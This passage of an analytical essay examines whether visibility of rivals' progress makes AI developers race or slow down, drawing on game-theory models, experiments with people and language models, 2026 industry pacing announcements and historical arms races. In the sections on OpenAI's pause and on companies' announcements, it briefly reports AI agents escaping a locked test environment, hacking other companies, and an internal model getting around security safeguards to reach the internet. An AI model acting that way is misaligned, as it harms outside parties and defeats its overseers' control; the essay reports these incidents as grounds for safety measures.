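A follower that stays in the race may also change its methods. In the model from *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower is more likely than the leader to choose a risky line of research, meaning only that its results are unpredictable, over a safer one that takes the same effort on average. But a developer that needs a lucky break to win may also be more willing to try methods it doesn't fully understand.

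### When a breakthrough encourages rivals

A rival's progress also shows that the goal can be reached. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) separates this encouragement effect from the competition effect, in which laggards lose heart because someone is ahead. The paper's contest has two competitors and two stages. Nobody knows at the start whether the first stage is possible, but if it is, the second is too. The organiser sees who has passed the first stage and decides when to announce it.

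Suppose that research costs 1 a month, the first stage takes two months on average if it is possible, and the second takes ten. Ignoring interest, a competitor that has passed the first stage will continue if the final prize is at least 10. A laggard that learns a rival has passed the first stage must catch up before it can compete on equal terms, so it needs a prize of at least 14. If the first stage took only one month, the laggard would need 12. A visible lead therefore drives out fewer rivals when catching up is easy or the prize is large.

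Openness can also discourage competitors when nobody has succeeded. If each competitor initially sees a 50% chance that the task is possible, one that knows only its own results will lower its estimate to 16% after three months of failure. If it also knows that its rival has failed, it will lower its estimate to 5%.

Bimpikis and colleagues find that when the prize is large enough to keep the laggard in the contest, secrecy makes it more likely that someone finishes, while openness makes the contest end sooner if anyone does. The organiser can do better than full openness by staying silent for a carefully chosen period, then announcing any progress so far and reporting all later progress immediately. This also beats permanent secrecy when the first stage is very unlikely to be possible and the second is very slow.

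The organiser in this model wants the innovation quickly, whereas someone worried about an AI race may want it delayed. That person can't just reverse the model's advice, because openness ends doubtful projects sooner but speeds up those that turn out to be possible.

### Why firms hide a breakthrough

Racers usually decide for themselves what to reveal. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can develop a product with an old method or first look for a faster one. Suppose the old method takes 24 months on average, while the new one takes 12 months to find and six more to use. Both firms begin by looking for the new method because it takes less time in total.

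If one firm finds the better method and the other can see this, the other should stop looking for it and use the old method it already has. The leader now needs only six more months on average to finish, so the laggard has a 17% chance of winning if it keeps searching and a 20% chance if it switches. Kim and Poggi call this a fall-back strategy, in which the laggard neither gives up nor works harder.

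This could matter for safety if the better method is also the safer one. A developer working on a more controllable kind of AI system might drop the project after seeing a rival's breakthrough, because only its existing methods could produce something in time. Kim and Poggi don't model safety, so this is an extension of their result.

A firm that expects its rival to react may prefer to hide the breakthrough. It could patent the new method and sell the rival a licence, and both would then work faster. But the patent also reveals the discovery, and a rival that can respond by returning to the old method will pay less for the licence. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal the breakthrough only when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects a firm that discovered a method independently and kept it secret, so that it can go on using the method after someone else patents it. Concealment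 slows innovation overall, since the rival has to find the method again.

Patent law may matter less to AI developers than to vaccine makers, but a larger prize is likely to discourage disclosure in AI too. If so, developers will volunteer less about their methods as the stakes rise, and rivals will be less able to infer from a developer's silence that it has made no progress.

### Experiments with people and language models

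In Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment, players who fell behind appeared to become less careful. The researchers recruited 471 people online to play technology companies, and 340 finished. The winner of a race received 100 units, worth £2, while each round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units. A setback wiped out all the winner's earnings from the race. If the winner had always chosen unsafe development, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

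Two of the planned hypotheses failed. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and the share of unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. A player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, also did not predict unsafe choices.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for the players' backgrounds and the course of the race. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

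In the version of the exploratory analysis most favourable to the paper's claim, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players had been safe. A simpler regression showed a weak effect in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead choosing unsafe development slightly more often. That may be partly because unsafe choices put players ahead. The paper's title, which states that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, is stronger than this evidence supports.

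The rules also gave laggards little reason to hold back, because a player who lost could not suffer a setback. Nobody could leave the race or save money by making less effort, so the experiment could not have detected discouragement. It did not vary visibility either.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with language models as players and again kept everything visible. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

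Position had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 84% to 87% of the time in every position unless the prompt included such a description.

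It is also unclear whether the models knew where they stood. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules of the game correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. These results are a reason to avoid using language models as stand-ins for people in simulated AI races, and they are weak evidence about how the people who run AI companies respond to a rival's lead.

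### Which conditions hold among AI developers?

The conditions for preemption look weak in AI today. Epoch AI's index shows that followers regularly overtake leaders. This may be partly because followers can imitate what the leader has already done, which makes catching up easier than going first. In Bimpikis and colleagues' model, when catching up is easier, a laggard will keep going for a smaller prize.

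There is also more than one prize. OpenAI and Anthropic are both growing quickly, and a company like IBM can develop small models without matching the frontier. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the follower quits because the race can't be profitable for two firms. If both can profit, seeing a leader is no reason to quit. Sharing a prize can even increase effort. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015) showed in *Contests for Experimentation* that a contest with hidden progress and a shared prize can produce more innovation than an open one in which the winner takes everything.

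State backing would make laggards even less likely to give up. If a government paid half of the laggard's costs in the example above, the prize needed to keep the laggard in the race would fall from 14 to 7. A government determined not to depend on a foreign rival's AI may also pay whatever a developer needs to continue. Its support then works like the binding commitment that the follower lacks in Fudenberg and colleagues' model. If both sides have such support, neither can expect the other to quit.

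A major developer that sees a rival ahead is therefore more likely to speed up or change its methods than to give up. Faster disclosure alone would probably not change this, because it shortens the delay in learning of a rival's progress but doesn't remove the other reasons to stay in the race. Giving up is more plausible for a smaller company that has no such backing and would have to pay for a full frontier programme to keep competing.

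This could change if a lead became impossible to close, for example because the leader's AI systems were speeding up its research faster than anyone could imitate the results. Followers might then give up, as the early models predict. But in those models, as Doraszelski describes them, the firms first compete intensely for a short time, and the winner then faces almost no competition for the rest of the race. Developers who expect a lead to become permanent soon have the strongest reason to race now, and if they can see that they are nearly level, none of them has a reason to drop out first.

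## Can rivals slow down together if they can see each other?

In the patent-race models, a firm that is level with its rival has no reason to slow down. AI developers may have a reason to, because they could all lose if the technology causes a disaster. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

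In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what makes coordination hard. In their model, the outcome depends on how quickly each firm learns what the other has done, as it did in the 1983 model Fudenberg co-wrote, in which a tiny lead ends a patent race.

### When everyone sees a stop at once

Two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both have stopped, a disaster may permanently wipe out both firms' profits.

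In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, every equilibrium ends the race no later than the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. From that point on, the extra profit from further progress no longer justifies the extra risk, so a firm left racing alone would stop. Either firm can therefore safely stop first, because the other will follow at once, and neither has a reason to go further.

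But a race that ends can still be very dangerous. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit by 40% a year. The hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, starts at 0.05 and grows at a rate of 50% a year. Both firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.4, after 4.2 years, by which time the chance that disaster has struck is 50%. A monopolist would have stopped at the same point. The firms take this much risk because they count only their own lost profits, and better information about each other would not change that.

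Competition adds to the danger when customers favour the more capable firm. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the race can go more than three times as far when market shares depend on relative capability as when each firm always gets half the market.

### When nobody notices a stop

If news of a firm's stop instead reaches its rival after a random delay, the rival keeps improving in the meantime and may still cause the disaster.

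In an example with a constant hazard of 0.5, the hazard is high enough that both firms would like to stop together immediately. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 40% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 20% a year, and firms discount future profit at 30% a year. Measured in years of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.67 to each firm and stopping together is worth 3.33. Stopping first is worth only 1.39 if the rival takes five years on average to notice, but 2.17 if it takes one year on average.

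With a five-year delay, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing does better to race too. Endless racing is therefore an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain eventually. If the average delay is less than two and a half years, stopping first is better than racing forever, and every equilibrium ends in a stop.

Faster news also gives firms a reason to wait. With a one-year delay, a firm whose rival has already stopped can keep racing until it hears the news. That position is worth 3.10, compared with 2.17 for stopping first. Each firm would rather stop second, so both may keep racing past the point where they would have liked to stop together. The advantage of stopping second shrinks as news speeds up. With a one-month delay, stopping second is worth 3.31 and stopping first is worth 3.15. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly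 proportional to the delay.

### How much trust a stop requires

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop after learning that the firm itself had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that will never stop, whatever it learns. In this version, trust is the probability each firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop under the right conditions.

When trust is low, firms race forever in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, either all willing firms stop on the same date or no firm ever stops. A firm will stop only if it expects its rival to stop at the same moment. When trust is high, a firm does better to stop first if its rival seems likely to keep racing, so two willing firms are unlikely to race forever.

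Faster news moves the boundaries between these zones in opposite directions. A firm that plans to stop on an agreed date may be tempted to continue until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Faster news reduces what it loses by waiting, so stopping together requires more trust. A firm that stops first needs its rival to follow soon, so stopping first requires less trust when news is faster. The table continues the example above.

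| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What happens if trust is 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 64% | 86% | Either a joint stop or an endless race |
| 18 months | 68% | 71% | Always an endless race |
| 1 year | 74% | 57% | Stopping first can pay |

Cutting the delay from two years to 18 months makes cooperation impossible, but cutting it to a year makes cooperation possible again. The harmful range here is narrow, from about 20 months down to 16. Fudenberg and Koh plot a case with twice the hazard and only about 8% trust, where the harmful range is wider, from an average delay of 2.3 periods down to about 0.6.

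A modest gain in transparency can therefore backfire, though a large one is less likely to. But in the table's example, even instant news would not make stopping first worthwhile if trust were below 29%.

### Pacing instead of stopping

Real developers can slow down without stopping and speed up again later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. Each firm can choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time, while safety advances at a fixed fraction, g, of that maximum. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. Firms in this model watch for the bad news that a rival has sped up, whereas firms in *Racing to Ruin* wait for the good news that a rival has stopped.

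Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5). A year of progress at full speed adds α = 0.4 to the growth rate of a firm's profit and subtracts β = 0.2 from its rival's. The discount rate is r = 0.3, and the hazard, λ, is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.10 a year. When the hazard is below 0.10, this gain outweighs the danger, and no agreement to pace can last. If one firm speeds up and its rival never responds, the first firm's profit grows faster by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 a year. When the hazard is 0.20 or more, a firm doesn't benefit from speeding up even if its rival never notices. Between these two values, pacing lasts only if a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to find out and race in response.

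Now suppose that firms keep new models internal for L years before deploying them. Rivals learn about the models only at deployment, which is also when profits and risks begin. A firm that secretly speeds up gets L years in which its products improve at full speed while its rival's improve at the agreed pace. After that, the rival's response reaches the market and both firms race forever.

Pacing forever is worth

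P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5

years of current profit. Speeding up is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r + λ − α + βg and b = r + λ − α + β. The first term is the profit before the rival's response takes effect, and the second is the profit afterwards. The rates a and b show how fast expected profit shrinks in each period, after discounting and allowing for disaster. The only difference is that the rival's progress costs the firm βg a year at the agreed pace and β a year at full speed.

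Pacing is stable as long as B(L) is no greater than P(0), so the longest lag it can survive, L*, solves B(L*) = P(0). With these numbers, a = λ and b = λ + 0.1, and the condition becomes

e^(−λL*) = (1 − 5λ)(1 + 10λ).

At a hazard of 0.15, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, which gives a lag of 3.1 years.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster within a year | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
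| 0.10 or less | 9.5% or less | None |
| 0.11 | 10.4% | 6 months |
| 0.15 | 13.9% | 3.1 years |
| 0.18 | 16.5% | 7.1 years |
| 0.20 or more | 18.1% or more | Any |

Disclosing internal progress earlier helps, but not by much in this example. Pacing needs a hazard of at least 0.119 with a one-year lag, and at least 0.105 with a three-month lag. Faster safety work would make more difference. If safety advanced at three-quarters of the maximum speed instead of half, both cutoffs would halve, and pacing at a hazard of 0.11 would hold at any lag.

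Larger commercial rewards make pacing harder. If α and β were five times as large, as they are in some of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, pacing would require a hazard of at least 0.5, or a 39% chance of disaster within a year. This is discouraging because OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are growing fast. However, the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing becomes easier if firms also care about harm to others.

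Racing can be stable even when pacing is too. The risk depends on the more capable firm, so a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the risk by slowing down alone. A leader can reduce it for a while, but may regret doing so. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The former leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Transparency can make a slowdown possible in this model, but the firms will slow down only if they expect each other to.

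The model probably understates the value of observing a developer's internal work, because it assumes that internal AI systems are harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking internal research before deployment.

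However, the model assumes that everyone eventually sees a rival's speed exactly. In practice, developers see results such as test scores, which can jump because of a lucky discovery as well as a broken promise. If the punishment is a permanent race, one misreading could end the cooperation.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader might also persuade a laggard to hold back by sharing its discoveries in return, as Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager proposed in *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they don't divert it to weapons.

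An example shows why both sides might agree. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the leader would win a race 80% of the time, and racing carries a 10% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The leader can expect 72 from the race and the laggard 18. If the laggard stands aside and the leader can then go slowly enough to remove the risk, they have the full 100 to divide. Any deal that gives the laggard between 18 and 28 leaves both better off.

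However, the discoveries the leader shares may help the laggard race. If they raise its chance of winning from 20% to 40%, it can take them, break the agreement and expect 36. The leader therefore has to share things that are useful but don't help much in the race, such as finished medicines rather than training methods, or share in instalments so that a laggard that cheats loses the rest. Both approaches work better if the leader can quickly see whether the laggard is keeping to the agreement.

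Sharing could also shorten the most awkward phase of pacing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that wants to pace first lets its rival catch up at full speed. If the rival is half a year of full-speed work behind and safety advances at half the maximum speed, catching up takes a year. Sharing the missing knowledge would close the gap at once, but the leader would lose the profits from its lead sooner.

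American developers have not offered China such a bargain. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes seeking coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. Amodei wants competitors to adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, but Anthropic doesn't ask for restraint in return.

### What the companies announced in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", and the number later reached 1,386. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They argued that no company or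 country could slow down alone.

Axios called the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's models give more reason for hope, because they suggest that when the danger is great enough, each developer would prefer to slow down if the others did.

OpenAI had already slowed down by then. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July break-in had forced the company to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports a further delay in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026)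 reports that Altman also told staff that month that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

Amodei made his own proposal the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, so its first unilateral step was to let outsiders see more. It left limits on speed to be agreed with others. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support for pacing.

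Agreeing on how to slow down was harder. By October, Altman was walking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that getting every frontier developer to accept one would be difficult.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company will wait longer if that work isn't finished, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety, according to *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

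About five hours later, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the whole industry adopt shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people, but they did not offer a matching delay. They also described the problem that Fudenberg and Koh study. In the passage translated in 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), they complain that OpenAI increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to the same standards. They add that the September pause brought a real competitive disadvantage.

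Estimates of how much Anthropic's delay will achieve differ. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given how close the leading American companies are. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. The forecasters expect more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

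Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks may be a large part of a company's lead over its nearest rival, even if it hardly changes the date dangerous AI arrives.

### Are the companies reciprocating?

Reciprocity means that one developer slows down because another has, and would speed up again if the other did. The announcements don't show this, since each company had reasons to act even if nobody followed. Anthropic made the length of its delay depend on its own security and alignment work, not on what its rivals do. OpenAI paused after its own models had broken out of their restrictions.

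The timing of the two November essays doesn't show that one was a response to the other either. Five hours is very little time to write and approve a company's position on superintelligence, so OpenAI had probably prepared its essay already. Both companies were also reacting to the same incidents over the summer and the same employee statement. When two companies slow down after a shared shock, it can look as if one is following the other.

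Competitors' continued work during a pause also does not mean that cooperation has failed. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader waits while the follower races until it catches up. Among companies only a few months apart, a six-week delay might only let the others catch up.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a company was keeping its promise. A delay in pretraining leaves little public trace until the next model appears, and a late release can have many causes. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training, but were also said to be working on more powerful models. A company may also pause for commercial reasons, because pausing a training run frees processors for paying customers. Siddiqui notes that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers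 to its $200 plan.

The announcements can still change how much developers trust each other. When a company gives up something valuable, its rivals have more reason to think it would be willing to stop. Moving 100 engineers away from capabilities is better evidence of this than signing a statement, and a long delay is better evidence than a short one. If Lifland's estimate is right and the delay slows progress only a little, it should do little to raise trust.

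Public statements could matter more if trust is already in the intermediate zone, where the same companies could either stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. A statement by hundreds of people at each company, including some of its leaders, may help change those expectations without any enforcement. It would not help if trust were so low that every equilibrium was a race.

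Amodei describes another way for restraint to spread, through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and it concerns safety practices, not speed. He also admits that leading gives Anthropic more influence but speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade, because rivals will copy both Anthropic's race to superintelligence and its safety standards, which he thinks are far too low.

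Getting China to reciprocate is harder. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as he could without losing to China. Unlike Anthropic's delay, his plan openly makes American restraint depend on how China responds.

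The companies may provide better evidence in 2027. If a rival catches up with Anthropic during the delay and then slows down too, that would match the pacing model's prediction. If the rival keeps racing and Anthropic responds by cutting its waiting periods, that would also be evidence of reciprocity, though not the kind Amodei hopes for.

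## What happened in past arms races when rivals learned each other's strength?

AI companies have been watching each other slow down for only a few months, but states have raced to build warships, bombs and missiles for more than a century. Their archives now show much of what each side knew at the time. Governments usually learned about a rival's weapons from spies, satellites or weapons tests, and seldom from voluntary disclosure. But the record shows how they react when they learn that a rival is stronger or weaker than they thought.

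### Planning for the worst

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described how a state that arms only to protect itself can make other states feel less safe. They can't tell whether its new weapons are for defence or attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, applies this argument to AI.

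Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, and each wants only to match the other. Their estimates of each other's missiles may be wrong by 20%, so each builds up to the highest plausible figure, 120. At the next count, the highest plausible figure is 144, and after four rounds each has 207 missiles. If the possible error were 10%, each would have 146, and if they could count exactly, both would stay at 100.

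States are also unsure of each other's motives. Andrew Kydd modeled this problem using game theory in the 1990s. A state that sees its rival arming can't tell whether the rival is greedy or frightened, so it grows more suspicious, and its response makes the rival more suspicious too. An exact count of missiles would prevent mistakes about a rival's strength, but it wouldn't show why the rival was arming.

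Fewer weapons also don't always make war less likely. Jervis pointed out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that arms control meant to prevent war has to rest on a theory of why wars start. Information about a rival's strength might reduce spending on weapons and still give one side a reason to attack.

### When a visible lead invites attack

A state that sees a rival gaining on it may attack before the rival becomes too strong. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds that perfect transparency about military investment prevents such wars. If everyone can see a state begin to build a decisive weapon, the threat of attack deters it from beginning. If it can build in secret, it may hope to finish the weapon before anyone can stop it. Its adversaries know this and may attack on suspicion, even when there is no weapon. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern,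 since Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, consider a programme that everyone knows about but whose progress may be secret. Suppose the leader would win a war 90% of the time while it alone has the new weapon, and 50% of the time once its rival has it too. War would cost each side a tenth of what they are fighting over, and each side values next year 10% less than this year. If λ is the chance that the rival gets the weapon within a year, the leader attacks when

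0.8 + 9λ(0.4 − 0.2) > 1.

Here 0.8 is what the leader expects from war after subtracting its own losses from fighting, and 9 is the combined weight of all future years. The leader stands to lose 0.4 in its chance of winning, minus the 0.2 that the two sides together would lose by fighting. The 1 on the right is the most the rival can offer for peace, which is everything in dispute until it has the weapon. The leader therefore attacks once λ passes 11%.

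If the leading state can watch its rival's weapons programme closely, it can wait to strike until the rival is about to succeed. If it sees nothing and puts the chance of success at 8% every year, it never strikes. If that estimate is right, the rival has a 57% chance of getting the weapon within ten years. Transparency can therefore deter a state from starting a programme, as Debs and Monteiro find, but a state that has already started one has good reason to hide how close it is to succeeding.

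Bas and Coe's model also explains why a leader might attack simply because its advantage is temporary. They apply it to the Musket Wars in early 19th-century New Zealand. Northern Māori tribes got guns from European traders first and expected other tribes to get them soon, so they attacked while they were ahead. By some estimates, the wars reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter.

Such wars are still rare, and *Peaceful Uncertainty* suggests this is partly because states have to guess how power will shift. Models that assume states can foresee the shift predict more wars than models that include this uncertainty. In this account uncertainty helps prevent war, whereas Jervis argues that it intensifies arms races.

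### When exposing a violation spreads it

Once states have agreed to limit a weapon, exposing a state that cheats usually helps. Other states can punish it, and those that keep the rules become more confident that they will hear about cheating. But exposure can lead to more cheating. A state that learns its neighbour has a forbidden weapon may want one to defend itself, and a state that learns of many violations may conclude that breaking the rules would hardly damage its reputation.

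A government that discovers a violation has a reason to keep quiet if it can't make the violator stop and expects other states to copy the violator if they find out. American officials have reasoned this way about nuclear weapons. In 1969 Richard Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding that Israel would not test or announce a bomb, and the United States stopped pressing it to give up its programme. But if other states suspect that the best-informed government hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them.

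The same could happen among AI developers that had agreed to pace themselves. In a group of five or six firms, if the others learned that one had broken the agreement and could not be stopped, they might break it too.

### What states choose to show

Revealing a secret weapon can impress a rival, but it also lets the rival prepare for the weapon. Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal secret capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that states have more reason to do so in a long peacetime competition, because they can gain politically by looking strong. It finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary may not be able to counter it.

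One example is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. At first, these submarines had to sail fairly close to the United States because their missiles had a short range. Later they stayed in protected waters near home, although longer-range missiles would have let them roam further. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, attributes this partly to the West's growing skill at hunting them. If he is right, the Soviets responded to visible American strength by retreating to safer waters.

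Holmes also points out that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works, as AI developers do when they publish test scores without training methods. But appearances can mislead. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck. American ships stored theirs inside the hull and looked weak, although their technology was much better.

Sometimes a state reveals a weapon to make its rival spend more on the wrong things. An article in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of two American stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, among successful attempts to make the Soviet Union waste resources. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses both aircraft as case studies of deliberate disclosure. The Pentagon had announced in 1980 that it was developing stealth technology, but it did not show these aircraft until November 1988. The Soviet Union collapsed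 three years later, so the unveiling itself had little time to distort Soviet spending, but the case still illustrates this motive for disclosure.

### The naval scare of 1909

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could now hope to catch up by building ships of the new type. Its naval law of 1908 provided for four large warships a year until 1911. The British knew this plan but not how fast German shipyards were carrying it out. Late in 1908, they learned that some yards had received contracts before the German parliament had voted the money. They also heard that the arms maker Krupp had greatly expanded its capacity to make guns.

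In March 1909 British ministers told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, spoke of 21 or more. The German ambassador assured the British that Germany would not have 13 until the end of 1912, but they would not rely on his word. The cabinet had been divided between ordering four ships and six, but after a public campaign it ordered eight.

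Germany had nine dreadnoughts in April 1912 and 13 at the end of the year, as the ambassador had said. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, did place contracts early, but he seems to have done so to keep the yards busy and hold down prices.

Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, suggested in 1909 that Britain and Germany let each other's naval attachés visit their shipyards to see how far the ships had got. The two governments discussed regular exchanges of shipbuilding information over the next few years but never reached an agreement.

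The case strongly supports the argument about worst-case planning. Britain ordered up to four extra ships because it overestimated a rival whose public statements were accurate. Visits to the shipyards could have confirmed those statements, because visitors would have seen any battleships under construction.

Historians disagree about how much the false estimate mattered. Arthur Marder attributed the decision to a sincere fear of Germany. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert have argued that financial limits and Admiral Fisher's own plans for the fleet shaped British naval policy more than Germany did. If so, the scare partly served people who already wanted ships. Matthew Seligmann has defended the Admiralty's intelligence as a reasonable basis for alarm. The government also justified the last four ships by pointing to new Austrian and Italian battleships.

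Better information would not have ended the Anglo-German naval race. Britain insisted on a clear naval lead, and Germany refused to accept one without political concessions. Germany expanded its programme again in 1912, when the 1909 naval scare was over and each side had a good idea of the other's strength.

### The German bomb that did not exist

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. The following summer, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and refugee scientists feared that Germany would build one first. The United States and Britain learned little about German progress over the next few years, so they planned as if Germany might be ahead. But German officials had concluded by 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept the research small.

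In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg that showed how far Germany was from an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one, did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left when he heard that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August.

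The Manhattan Project is the clearest case of a race that began out of fear of a rival and continued after the fear proved unfounded. It was started because Germany might build an atomic bomb first, but by late 1944, when evidence showed that Germany was not close to building one, the project had other purposes. A committee discussing possible targets in May 1943 had already favoured the Japanese fleet, partly because Japan would learn less than Germany from a bomb that failed to explode. The project had cost nearly $2 billion, and its leaders wanted results. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project, later recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity.

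Historians dispute how much the Soviet Union mattered in the American decision to use the atomic bomb. Gar Alperovitz argued that American leaders used it largely to intimidate Moscow. Barton Bernstein thinks these leaders had long assumed they would use it to win the war and saw its effect on Moscow as a bonus. In either case, they still had a reason to use the bomb after learning that Germany didn't have one.

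American secrecy probably kept Germany from racing harder for an atomic bomb. German physicists interned in England in August 1945 were astonished by the news of Hiroshima because they had thought their own work was ahead. Had they known about the American project, they would have had a much stronger case for more money. German secrecy had the opposite effect, making the Americans race against an opponent that was barely trying.

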